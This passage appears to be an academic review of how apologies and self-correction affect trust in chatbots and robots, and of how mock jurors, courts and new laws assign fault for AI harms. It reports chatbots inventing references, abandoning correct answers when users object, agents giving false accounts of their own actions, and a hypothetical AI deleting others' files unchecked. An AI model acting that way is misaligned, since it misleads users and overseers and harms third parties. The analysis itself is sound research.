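"Internal" is equally broad, because it covers both a robot's broken speech module and its lack of integrity, and only the broken module is an innocent failure of ability. *Trust violations due to error or choice* tested this difference in a simulated military mission. A partner led the participant into danger, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen a faster route despite the risk. Participants who were told it was an error regained their opinion of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while those told it was a choice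 regained only their opinion of its ability. The results were similar for robotic and human partners.

The messages may also differ in how lasting they make the cause seem. For the master's thesis *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, Zhang (2021) showed 291 students videos of a small humanlike robot that answered questions about prescriptions and made mistakes. The robot apologised and blamed itself, apologised and blamed an outside cause, denied the fault or did nothing. Each student saw up to three videos, which gave 743 usable sets of ratings. Unlike most researchers in this field, Zhang also asked participants what they thought had caused the failure.

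Students who thought the cause was temporary trusted the robot's competence more, but whether they placed the cause inside or outside the robot made no detectable difference. This fits Weiner's view that expectations depend mostly on how stable a cause seems. For example, a faulty speech module is an internal cause that can be replaced, and a user who always asks vague questions is an external cause that will persist. If experiments on apologies vary the location of the cause without controlling how lasting it seems, we should expect their results to conflict.

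But perceived stability explained only about 8% of the variation in trust. In the published version of the study, *Sorry, it was my fault*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023) report that an apology with an internal attribution worked better than denial but no better than an apology with an external one. After a failure of competence, denial was worse than no response. For a company, avoiding a false denial is probably more important than choosing between the two kinds of apology.

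### Which apologies people prefer from a chatbot

The robots and advisers in these experiments made fairly simple mistakes. *Who's Sorry Now* studied errors typical of language models, using three stories about a user named Alice. One is nearly identical to the student's case: Alice asks a chatbot for a reference on mindfulness, looks it up and finds it doesn't exist. In another, the chatbot gives her the wrong time for a reservation. In the third, it suggests nursing or teaching after she has said she likes solving problems and working in teams.

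The 162 participants saw pairs of apologies and chose the one they preferred. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory apology added a cause, such as a difference in time zones, and an empathic one described the harm, such as wasted research time. Every apology came with the same successful correction.

| Error | Order of preference | Differences unlikely to be chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
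| Gender bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented reference | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Participants generally liked explanations. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated learning why the error happened. But about 12% of those who rejected one thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem in the bias story, where the chatbot attributed its assumption about women to stereotypes in its training data. Some participants thought this explanation avoided responsibility, although it may well have been true.

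The invented reference produced no clear preference. The researchers suggest that people have little experience of such errors, because a person caught inventing a source seldom apologises as freely as a chatbot does. The chatbot's explanation may be another reason. A missed time zone sounds like a temporary slip, but the chatbot blamed the false reference on generating text from patterns "without real-time verification". That cause is lasting, so readers should expect more false references. The chatbot then offered another reference in the same message, and Alice replied, "Yes, that sounds right."

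Participants were less willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the chatbot invented a reference than after it gave a wrong time, though they did not report significantly more anger. One wrote, "If it is making up an article to cite, that is a major problem." About 15% of comments on the invented reference mentioned using the chatbot differently, which may be better than forgiving it or giving it up.

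The study also asked whether chatbots have control over and responsibility for what they do. In 39% of their explanations, participants described chatbots as just code. One wrote that a chatbot "only does what it is coded to do". In another 31%, they pointed to the people behind the chatbot, including its developers and users. One participant wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible." In about 30%, they emphasised that chatbots are machines without consciousness.

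Most participants did not think a chatbot could be responsible, yet they still had preferences about how it should accept responsibility, as the Computers Are Social Actors thesis would predict. The researchers ask how users would react if the apology blamed the code, the programmer or the company instead, but they did not test these versions or a chatbot that corrected the error without apologising. The results therefore show which apology people prefer to read, but not which one restores trust or whether apologising helps at all.

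### Self-correction and correction by someone else

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) studied who should correct a chatbot's error. The researchers recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and mentioned its own favourite food. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how much they believed it. After more small talk, Drew, a webpage or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

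The three corrections worked about equally well. On a seven-point scale, belief in the false claim fell by 2.8 points when Drew corrected itself, 3.0 when Dr. Kerry corrected it, and 2.6 when the correction came from a webpage. These differences were well within what chance could produce, although the study could have missed small real differences.

| Who corrected Drew | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) |
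|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Participants trusted Drew more when it corrected itself, by about 0.8 points. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that did not damage Drew's credibility. The experiment does not quite show this, because participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only once, after the correction. Without an earlier rating or a group that saw no correction, we cannot tell whether self-correction prevented a loss of trust, repaired one or raised trust above its starting point. Drew also had an extra chance to make a good impression in the self-correction group, because there it presented the evidence itself and discussed it with the participant.

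The number of participants is also uncertain. Sen and Lee report 120 people in three groups of 40, but the degrees of freedom in their main tests (2 and 99) imply that they analysed only 102. They do not explain what happened to the other 18. If people who disliked Drew were more likely to drop out of one group than another, the comparison could be misleading.

Participants' comments suggest why self-correction might help. Some took it as a sign of honesty, and others thought Drew had made a mistake in good faith. One wrote, "It tells me that he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong." In the expert group, by contrast, one participant saw the error as a lapse of integrity rather than ability, and thought Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

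Sen and Lee interpret the favourable comments as a change in attribution, from incompetence to external factors such as incomplete information. But they inferred this from written answers that one researcher had sorted into themes, and did not ask all participants to rate the cause of the error. The comments fit other explanations just as well. For example, someone who thinks Drew "learns" may still attribute the error to Drew but regard it as temporary.

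The study also links trust to the friendly conversation before the error. In the self-correction group, people who had disclosed more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38), while the other groups showed almost no such link. A statistical model based on four ratings of the conversation explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change in the self-correction group. That is surprisingly high for a group of at most 40 people, especially as the researchers compared many combinations of eight possible predictors. The link would probably be weaker in a new sample.

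Sen and Lee advise designers to build rapport before an error occurs, because it could help later corrections. Rapport may also make users more likely to believe the error in the first place. One participant in the webpage group reflected that Drew had seemed credible, but "that was probably because he was so pleasant".

### When the error happens again

The three chatbot studies (Chen and colleagues, Sen and Lee, and *Who's Sorry Now*) each tested the response to a single error. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will see it make many mistakes, and a message that works once may not work again.

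Esterwood and Robert studied a robot that failed repeatedly and tried to repair trust each time. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that by the third failure, none of its strategies fully restored trust. Esterwood concludes that robots should master a task before trying to win back trust in how they do it, or they may lose that trust permanently. However, Webb and colleagues point out that the failures may have followed one another too quickly for trust to recover, so the experiment doesn't prove that three failures destroy trust permanently.

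*Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that people lost more trust in a robot that made a promise and broke it than in one that gave a general apology. Breaking the promise is a second failure, and it may make the robot seem dishonest as well as incompetent. In Weiner's terms, each new error is also evidence that the cause is lasting, so people have less reason to believe another assurance that it is temporary.

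A chatbot should therefore promise only what its developer can deliver. "I'll check every reference from now on" is a reasonable promise if the chatbot has a search tool and instructions to use it, but not if it will forget the conversation by the next day. A company could make such a promise more credibly, since it can change the software.

### Showing improvement instead of promising it

People have better grounds for trust when a system's performance improves. Sen and Lee cite a 2024 experiment by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves in which participants saw that an AI adviser had improved after an error, and their trust rose above its original level. In Esterwood and Robert's experiment, a robot that used words alone never fully regained trust. The two experiments used different systems and tasks, so they do not directly test actions against words, but the difference is what one would expect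 if people care about how a system performs after an error.

Webb and colleagues' firefighting game shows how words and later performance can work together. The 38 players searched a burning building with a robot that helped them put out the larger fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was guiding someone else out of the building. Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy," while the others learned why. The robot then helped both groups as before.

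| Trust in the robot (1–10) | Just before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Explanation | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups, so the explanation did little to soften the immediate disappointment. By the end, players who had received the explanation had regained almost all the trust they had lost, and the others had regained about half. The second group had only the robot's later help to go on, so good performance alone may restore a good deal of trust. But this experiment tested a refusal rather than a mistake. The explanation could reveal that the robot had been doing something useful, whereas a false reference is still false after it has been explained.

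Improvement is also harder to see in a chatbot than in a robot that carries boxes or fights fires. A user who never checks references won't notice that they have become more reliable, and may be just as impressed by a chatbot that only sounds more confident than before. Developers can help by publishing how often a model invents references before and after an update, or by linking to each source so that users can check it in seconds.

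### Whether attribution causes trust to recover

Many of these studies assume that a message restores trust by changing what people think caused the error. None of them tests that whole sequence, from message to restored trust, for a chatbot.

Kim and Song varied the message and tracked trust, so their first experiment is good evidence that the wording can matter, but it does not establish why. An agent that takes the blame may seem more polite or more honest without changing anyone's view of what caused the error. Chen and colleagues checked what participants believed about the cause. People who read that the system had retrieved inaccurate information agreed more strongly that this was the cause (6.3 out of 7) than people who read that the user was at fault (3.5). But 3.5 is close to the middle of the scale, so many of those who read that the user was at fault were apparently not convinced.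 Chen and colleagues also did not test whether these beliefs accounted for the differences in trust.

Zhang measured both attribution and trust, but the link between them is a correlation. Students may have trusted the robot more because they thought a failure was temporary, or they may have assumed the failure was temporary because they already liked the robot.

Kim and Song's second experiment comes closer to a causal test, because the belief that AI can improve is partly a belief about whether its faults will last. That belief was associated with a smaller loss of trust, but it concerns AI in general, not the cause of a particular error, and it did not produce the strongest recovery. The clearest support for the full chain still comes from Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais, who studied apologies between people.

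Researchers could test whether an explanation affects trust by changing what users blame, separately from any apology. After the same error, some users would read on a status page that a search tool had been down for an hour, while others would read that the model often invents references. Neither message would express regret. If the first group trusted the chatbot more afterwards, and users' beliefs about the cause explained the difference, this would suggest that attribution affects trust. Adding an apology for half of each group would show how much the apology itself contributes to trust.

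### When restored trust does harm

In most of these experiments, a greater recovery of trust counts as a better result. Chen and colleagues define complete repair as a return to the level of trust before the failure, which is a sensible goal only if that level was right.

Suppose a chatbot invents one reference in ten. A student who uses ten references per essay without checking them will submit one false reference per essay on average. After failing an essay, the student spends ten minutes per essay checking all ten and catches the false ones. The chatbot then apologises so convincingly that the student fully trusts it again and stops checking. The next essay will again contain one false reference on average.

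If the developer has since reduced the error rate to one in ten thousand, the student who keeps checking everything is wasting time, and a message that restores trust is helpful. But an apology can have the same wording whether or not the error rate has fallen, so researchers cannot tell from its effect on trust whether it did any good.

Self-correction carries a particular risk of overtrust. Sen and Lee cite research by Bluvstein and co-authors in which people thought that agents who corrected their own errors were more capable than agents who made none. Catching an error is a useful ability, but someone who sees a corrected error has also learned that the agent makes errors. Participants who admired Drew made a similar inference. One believed that Drew "learns and updates his sources" but had no good evidence for this, because the researchers had planned both the false claim and its correction.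 The participants who trusted Drew less after reading a webpage may have judged the chatbot more accurately, since it had just misinformed them.

Harland and colleagues think an apology can instead help people calibrate their trust, by showing them where the system went wrong and what to expect in future. This would require explanations that sometimes lower trust. In *Who's Sorry Now*, about 7% of those who chose an explanatory apology said it would help them use the chatbot better, and about the same share of those who rejected one said the explanation made the chatbot less credible. If the explanation was true, this second reaction may be a success for calibration, even though a company that wants satisfied customers would count it as a failure. But the explanation may also be false, like the accounts that Replit's agent and Grok gave of their own behaviour.

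Webb and colleagues suggest aiming for a "good enough" level of trust in emergency teams, where people have to keep working with a robot after it disappoints them. For chatbots, "good enough" should depend on the task. A student can reasonably trust a chatbot to suggest search terms while checking every reference it gives. A single rating of trust from 1 to 7 can't show that difference. Researchers would learn more by giving people both right and wrong answers after the apology and counting how often they accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Kim and Song's investment game would suit this well, since each piece of advice turns out to be good or bad.

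### Apologies for correct answers

Chatbots also apologise when they have made no mistake. According to *Who's Sorry Now*, current chatbots readily take responsibility for anything that displeases the user. A person might ask what was wrong or defend the original answer. When challenged on whether 9791 was prime, the chatbot in Pütz and Esposito's experiment changed its answer both when it was wrong and when it was right.

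Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Beyond bullshit*, see a more basic problem than bad timing. They argue that chatbots produce the words of an apology because people use such words, and that there are reasons to doubt whether a chatbot can apologise at all, since a serious apology requires a moral agent. Even without a moral agent behind them, the words could be useful in the way a warning light is, but only if they appeared more often when something was wrong. If a chatbot apologises whenever a user objects, the apology is no evidence of whether the objection was right.

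Tests of chatbots can encourage this behaviour. In *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, Hill, Owen and Hough (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 instructions for recovering from errors in a tone that suited the task. They asked it to do tasks such as correcting grammar or explaining a psychological theory, then told it, "I don't think that is right. Please try again," whether or not the answer contained a mistake. Other copies of the model scored the replies on nine criteria, including identifying the error.

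Replies that followed the instructions scored 77%, and replies without them scored 49%. The study had only four conversations in each group and no human participants, so it is an early trial of the method. Its scoring also has a problem that extends beyond this study, because a model can earn points for identifying an error when it invents a fault in a correct answer, and may lose points when it politely stands by that answer.

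An unwarranted apology could be worse for the student than none. If the student doubts a genuine reference and the chatbot apologises and replaces it with an invented one, the essay gets worse and the chatbot seems admirably honest. The student will also blame the chatbot for the supposed error, when the only mistake was their own doubt, and the self-serving bias makes them unlikely to question that. A chatbot with access to a library catalogue could look the article up before replying, show the student the record if it exists, and apologise only if it doesn't.

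## How mock jurors, courts and laws assign responsibility

An AI system cannot be liable, so when it seems to be at fault, a victim can be compensated only if a person or company is held responsible. Researchers have tested whom mock jurors blame in such cases, and recent rulings and laws address parts of the same problem.

### A mock jury in three phases

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen and colleagues report a preregistered experiment in which 199 Americans judged invented lawsuits over accidental harm involving generative AI. In each, a victim had lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used the AI system and the company that developed and deployed it. Each participant judged two of four cases, which gave 398 sets of answers.

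| Case | What happened | Records in which the AI received some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | An AI told to fix a slow website deleted another business's files from a shared server | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan made fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, and a scammer played one to her husband | 15.6% |
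| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor and fasted on a friend's suggestion | 9.5% |

Participants first learned the three conditions for legally relevant fault: the party acted without reasonable care, the harm probably would not have happened if it had taken such care, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. A surgeon who infects a patient by operating with unwashed hands meets all three. Participants had to answer practice questions about these conditions correctly before starting the main study.

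In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned how the law turns these percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator on the page showed who would owe what.

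Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. This is more than the 21% of ChatGPT users who held ChatGPT responsible in Zhan and colleagues' survey, but the mock jurors could name several parties and judged two cases. If we count records instead of people, the AI received some fault in 25% of them.

Participants who blamed the AI had different views of it. One gave it 65% of the fault for the deleted files because it had not checked with anyone first, and saw no separate fault in the company, which had not been directly involved. Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. The second participant used the AI's share to describe something the company had done.

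Participants who saw more of a mind in AI assigned it only slightly more fault, if any. Fault had a correlation of 0.12 with how far they thought AI systems could plan and control themselves, and 0.11 with how far they thought AI systems could feel pain and pleasure. Both correlations could be due to chance, and the study was large enough to make a correlation above 0.3 unlikely. Joo found a clearer link, but asked about the AI in each story, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants used in daily life. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 66% of participants also gave the lowest possible rating to both questions about feeling, which left little variation that could correlate with fault.

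The factors in the Path Model of Blame did better. When the model implied that one party deserved more fault than another, participants assigned that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% for randomly shuffled answers. But when two parties had the same factors, their shares differed by ten points or less only 37% of the time, compared with 27% for shuffled answers. The model therefore predicts fairly well which party gets more of the fault, but it predicts the size of each share poorly.

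### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that participants first gave to the AI and then moved to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed the AI. They measured it in two ways. V1, D1, U1 and A are the percentages of fault that a participant gave the victim, deployer, user and AI in the first phase, and V2, D2 and U2 are the percentages for the victim, deployer and user in the second.

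Absolute leakage = (V2 − V1) + (U2 − U1)

Proportional leakage = (V2 − k × V1) + (U2 − k × U1), where k = 100 ÷ (100 − A)

Absolute leakage is the total number of points that the victim and the user gain. It is zero if the company takes over the AI's whole share and nothing else changes. Proportional leakage counts only the victim's and user's gains beyond those they would get if all three remaining shares were multiplied by k to add up to 100 again.

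In the first phase, three participants each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then handled the AI's 15% in quite different ways.

| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −8 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 |

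For P033, the victim's share rose by 15 points and the user's by 10, so absolute leakage is 25 points. The proportional figure multiplies the original shares by k = 100 ÷ 85, or about 1.18, which gives the victim 11.8, the company 47.1 and the user 41.2. The victim ended up 13.2 points above that level and the user 3.8 above it, so proportional leakage is about 17 points.

The 25 points are more than the AI ever had. P033 also took 10 points away from the company and seems to have reconsidered the whole case, so "leakage" is not quite the right word.

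By the absolute measure, fault shifted in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it shifted in 26 of 95 records (27%), going only to the user in 13, only to the victim in 10 and to both in three. The proportional measure excludes the two records that had given the AI all of the fault, because the formula doesn't work for them. Both counts ignore very small shifts.

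### Why the choice of measure matters

In most of the 71 records, as in P099's, the victim and the user gained fault, but no more than their original shares would predict. P099 explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". Whether this counts as a leak depends on who should have borne the AI's share. The absolute measure uses a baseline in which the company should absorb all of it. Nguyen and colleagues present arguments for this view but do not commit to it.

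The proportional measure has a precedent in American law, where courts commonly divide the shortfall left by a wrongdoer who cannot pay among the others in proportion to their fault. In one Californian case, the solvent parties' shares rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. If an AI system is like a bankrupt stranger who helped cause the harm, P099 followed the usual rule. If it is more like the company's employee or product, the company should have received all 15 points, as it did from P167.

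Even the 27% may not reflect a bias against users and victims. Based on the percentages for each case, about 25 of the 97 records came from the fake kidnapping and the weight-loss plan. Nguyen and colleagues wrote those cases with no evidence that the company caused the harm, so participants who moved the AI's share to the user or the victim may have been responding to the facts. The study also had no group that repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may have come from participants simply reconsidering their answers. And the percentages are based on the number of records, so a user whose share rose by two points can count as much as one whose share rose by 30.

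The sample was also narrow, since all participants had a university degree and regularly did paid online studies. They worked alone from a one-paragraph story, whereas real jurors hear lawyers argue over where the fault lies and then have to persuade one another. These differences could make leakage either rarer or more common in real juries.

### What leakage costs the victim

In most American states, a victim's own fault reduces their compensation, and a few states refuse compensation to a victim with any fault at all. When several defendants are at fault, each pays only for its own share under proportionate liability, but joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole amount owed from any one of them.

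Suppose the author of the leaked manuscript lost $100,000 and the editor who uploaded it has no money. Under proportionate liability, the company would pay the author $55,000 with P167's percentages and $30,000 with P033's. Joint and several liability would raise these sums to $90,000 and $75,000, because the company would also have to cover the editor's share. The author would still receive $15,000 less with P033's percentages, because P033 assigned the author 15 percentage points more of the responsibility than P167 did.

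Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Jurors might, however, invent fault in a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The last phase tested this by teaching some participants rules with a threshold, where a small change in fault greatly changes the amount paid. Only 10 of 258 records under these rules crossed the threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 records from participants who learned rules without a threshold.

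Some participants who crossed the threshold gave reasons unrelated to money. One raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the level at which it might have to pay everything, on the assumption that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the story contained no such promise. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which preserved the victim's claim, but otherwise repeated the earlier explanation.

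These cases were rare, but the test left out the strongest temptation to stretch the facts, which is knowing that the user cannot pay. American courts generally keep such information from jurors, so participants did not have it. A juror who guesses that an ordinary person cannot find $100,000 may still be more willing to stretch the facts. The estimates for the individual rules are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

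### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Two ideas from research on automation lead to different predictions about who is blamed for a machine's part in an error. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the first, the responsibility gap, in 2004. Traditionally, a machine's maker or operator is held responsible for what it does because they can control it. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns and changes its behaviour, so it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what it does.

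In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies technology and society, argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

The mock jurors left almost no gap in responsibility. Most of them never gave the AI any fault, and those who did reassigned it elsewhere. However, the answer form required percentages that added up to 100, so jurors could not say that part of the harm was nobody's fault. Jurors may also fill the gap by holding someone responsible who could not have prevented the harm. Matthias was also writing about who deserves to be held responsible, and he would count that as a mistake rather than a solution.

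Elish's idea that the operator absorbs the blame fits some of the records. By the proportional measure, the user gained fault in 16 records, but the victim, who in most cases had not used the AI, gained fault in 13. The users also had some control over what happened. The editor, for example, could have read the novel instead of uploading it. The loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues are closer to what Elish describes, because participants held an employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI.

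In ordinary chatbot errors, the user is often also the victim. The student who submitted a false reference is both, so any responsibility that a juror shifts from the chatbot to the user or the victim falls on the student.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts.

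Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied within 90 days and received no refund, although an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

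Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of what the airline's argument implied, though many accounts attribute it to Air Canada.

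To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The airline said that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or why they would know which part to believe. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, which included interest, fees and $650.88 in damages for the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares.

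This result matches the majority view in the YouGov poll that a company should answer for what its chatbot tells customers. Rivers did not have to redistribute the chatbot's share of the fault, as the mock jurors did, because he had decided that the chatbot was just part of the website and so had no share.

The student would have a harder case than Moffatt, a customer who asked a company about its own prices, which the company was in the best position to know. The developer of a general chatbot has made no promise about academic journals, and a court might well find it unreasonable for a student to rely on a reference without checking it before submitting it.

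### Google's AI Overviews in German courts

German courts have had to decide whether text written by a company's AI counts as the company's own statement. Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled on 28 May that it does. Two related publishing companies had sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone searched for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It also linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with.

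A search engine in Germany normally has only limited liability for what other people's websites say, and must act only when someone reports an obvious violation. Google claimed the same protection for its overviews. The court refused because the overview had rearranged and reworded its sources, and above all because it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could also have checked the overview against those pages, whereas it has no practical way to check whether the pages themselves are true.

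The court was also concerned about a gap much like the one Matthias described. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because the owners had never accused them of anything. If Google were not liable either, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over a false statement that anyone could read.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it excused the statement. Some people read only a newspaper's front page, and German law protects those defamed by a headline even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

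The judgment is narrower than some reports suggest. It forbids Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awards no damages. The false statements were about the publishers, so the court did not decide what Google would owe a user who believed one. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual.

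The German ruling that Google is liable is not final. The court granted an interim injunction, a quick order that does not settle the dispute for good, and Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's July entry on the case, *Germany*, lists the injunction as in force.

Other German courts may not follow the Munich ruling. In LG Berlin II (2026), a trademark owner argued before the Berlin Regional Court that the operator of the AI controls its algorithms and creates new content with it. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the court was not persuaded and treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google is liable only as an indirect contributor. Both rulings could stand because trademark law and the law on damaging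 statements deal with different questions, but the courts disagree about whether an overview is just another form of search result.

A third case involved AI Mode, a part of Google Search that writes longer answers. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. After Google declined to act on the doctor's complaint, a regional court in Aachen banned the false answers by interim injunction. Because Google already knew of the error, it might have been liable even under the more lenient Berlin approach.

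### Whether a disclaimer protects the company

A disclaimer can still carry legal weight after these rulings, but how much depends on who is suing and what the disclaimer is supposed to do.

A disclaimer may be a contract term in which the user agrees not to hold the company liable. Air Canada made a similar argument based on its fare conditions but did not submit the relevant text, so the tribunal never decided whether they would have protected it. Such a term could not protect Google against the Munich publishers or the Aachen doctor, because they were not suing as users and somebody else's agreement with Google could not take away their rights.

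A disclaimer may also make it unreasonable to rely on an answer. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because nothing on the site suggested that the chatbot was less trustworthy than the other pages. ChatGPT's disclaimer does suggest that its answers may be unreliable, which would probably count against the student.

Finally, a disclaimer may affect whether readers take a statement as fact. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim in 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. One reason was that, given OpenAI's warnings and what the journalist knew, a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The Munich court reached the opposite result, but it noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so Google could argue that a clear warning there would change the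 outcome. The court's remark about usefulness suggests that it would be sceptical, since a company can hardly promote a summary as a time-saver and then expect everyone to verify it.

The mock jury offers some evidence on specific warnings. In the weight-loss case, the AI had advised anyone with a kidney condition to see a doctor first. Participants assigned the man who ignored this an average of 64% of the fault, although Nguyen and colleagues had written the case aiming for about 50%. One participant wrote that the victim bore most of the fault because he had ignored the warning. The study had no version without the warning, and a friend's advice to fast, not the AI's diet plan, harmed the man. Still, a warning that says what a particular person should do about a particular danger gives that person a much clearer duty than a notice under every answer does.

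### New laws in Europe, California and Colorado

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so victims must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them.

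The directive rules out some of the arguments made in the court cases. A company cannot exclude this liability by contract, so a disclaimer in its terms of service would not remove it. But a victim who was also at fault can receive less compensation, and ignoring a clear warning might count as fault.

The directive would do little for people like Moffatt or the student, however. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data, but not a failed essay or purely financial losses such as an overpriced ticket. Its introductory text also says that information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical answer is a defect in the software or merely false information.

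A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it, and can argue that other people share the fault.

In the data-loss case, such a law would stop the company from encouraging jurors to reason like the participant who assigned 65% of the fault to the AI and none to the company. It would not prevent leakage, because the law applies to people who use or develop AI and does not prescribe who receives the share a juror would have given to the machine. A Californian juror could still move that share to the user or the victim.

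As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, a Colorado law divides fault between an AI system's developer and its deployer according to how much each contributed. The state passed the law in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI act, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination law, over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. An employer that rejects applicants with the help of a biased system might share liability with the system's developer, but an airline whose chatbot misquotes a fare would not be covered. In other cases, Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract.

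### Who should bear the AI's share

The case for assigning the AI's share of fault to the company rests largely on comparing the AI to an employee. When an employee carelessly harms someone at work, the employer is generally liable for the employee's share as well as its own. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which the jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the 60% threshold for joint and several liability. In the manuscript case, adding the AI's share to the company's would give the company 55%, as P167 did.

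*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that letting companies blame their AI for errors would reward them for replacing people with it. A company that hires a writer is liable for the writer's errors, so if it could blame an AI for the same errors, switching to AI would save the salary and remove the liability. Another argument comes from product law. The Californian judge Roger Traynor argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure itself against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers, while an injured person may have to bear the whole loss.

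The cost to companies could be large. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high if many searches show no AI Overview, and Schneier accepts that most errors are harmless. But even a tiny proportion of harmful ones could lead to many lawsuits, and a company might then withdraw a feature that helps most of its users. Joint and several liability would be hardest on small developers, which might have to pay a careless user's entire share.

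The usual argument for leaving some of the fault with users is that they can be careless too. A user who hands over a server password without mentioning that the server also holds a neighbour's files has contributed to what follows, and would have less reason to be careful if the company always paid. This is a good reason for users to keep the share that their own carelessness earns, but not for giving them the AI's share as well. In the manuscript case, P033 gave the editor 35% of the fault when the AI was on the list and 45% when it was not, though the editor had done nothing more to deserve the increase.

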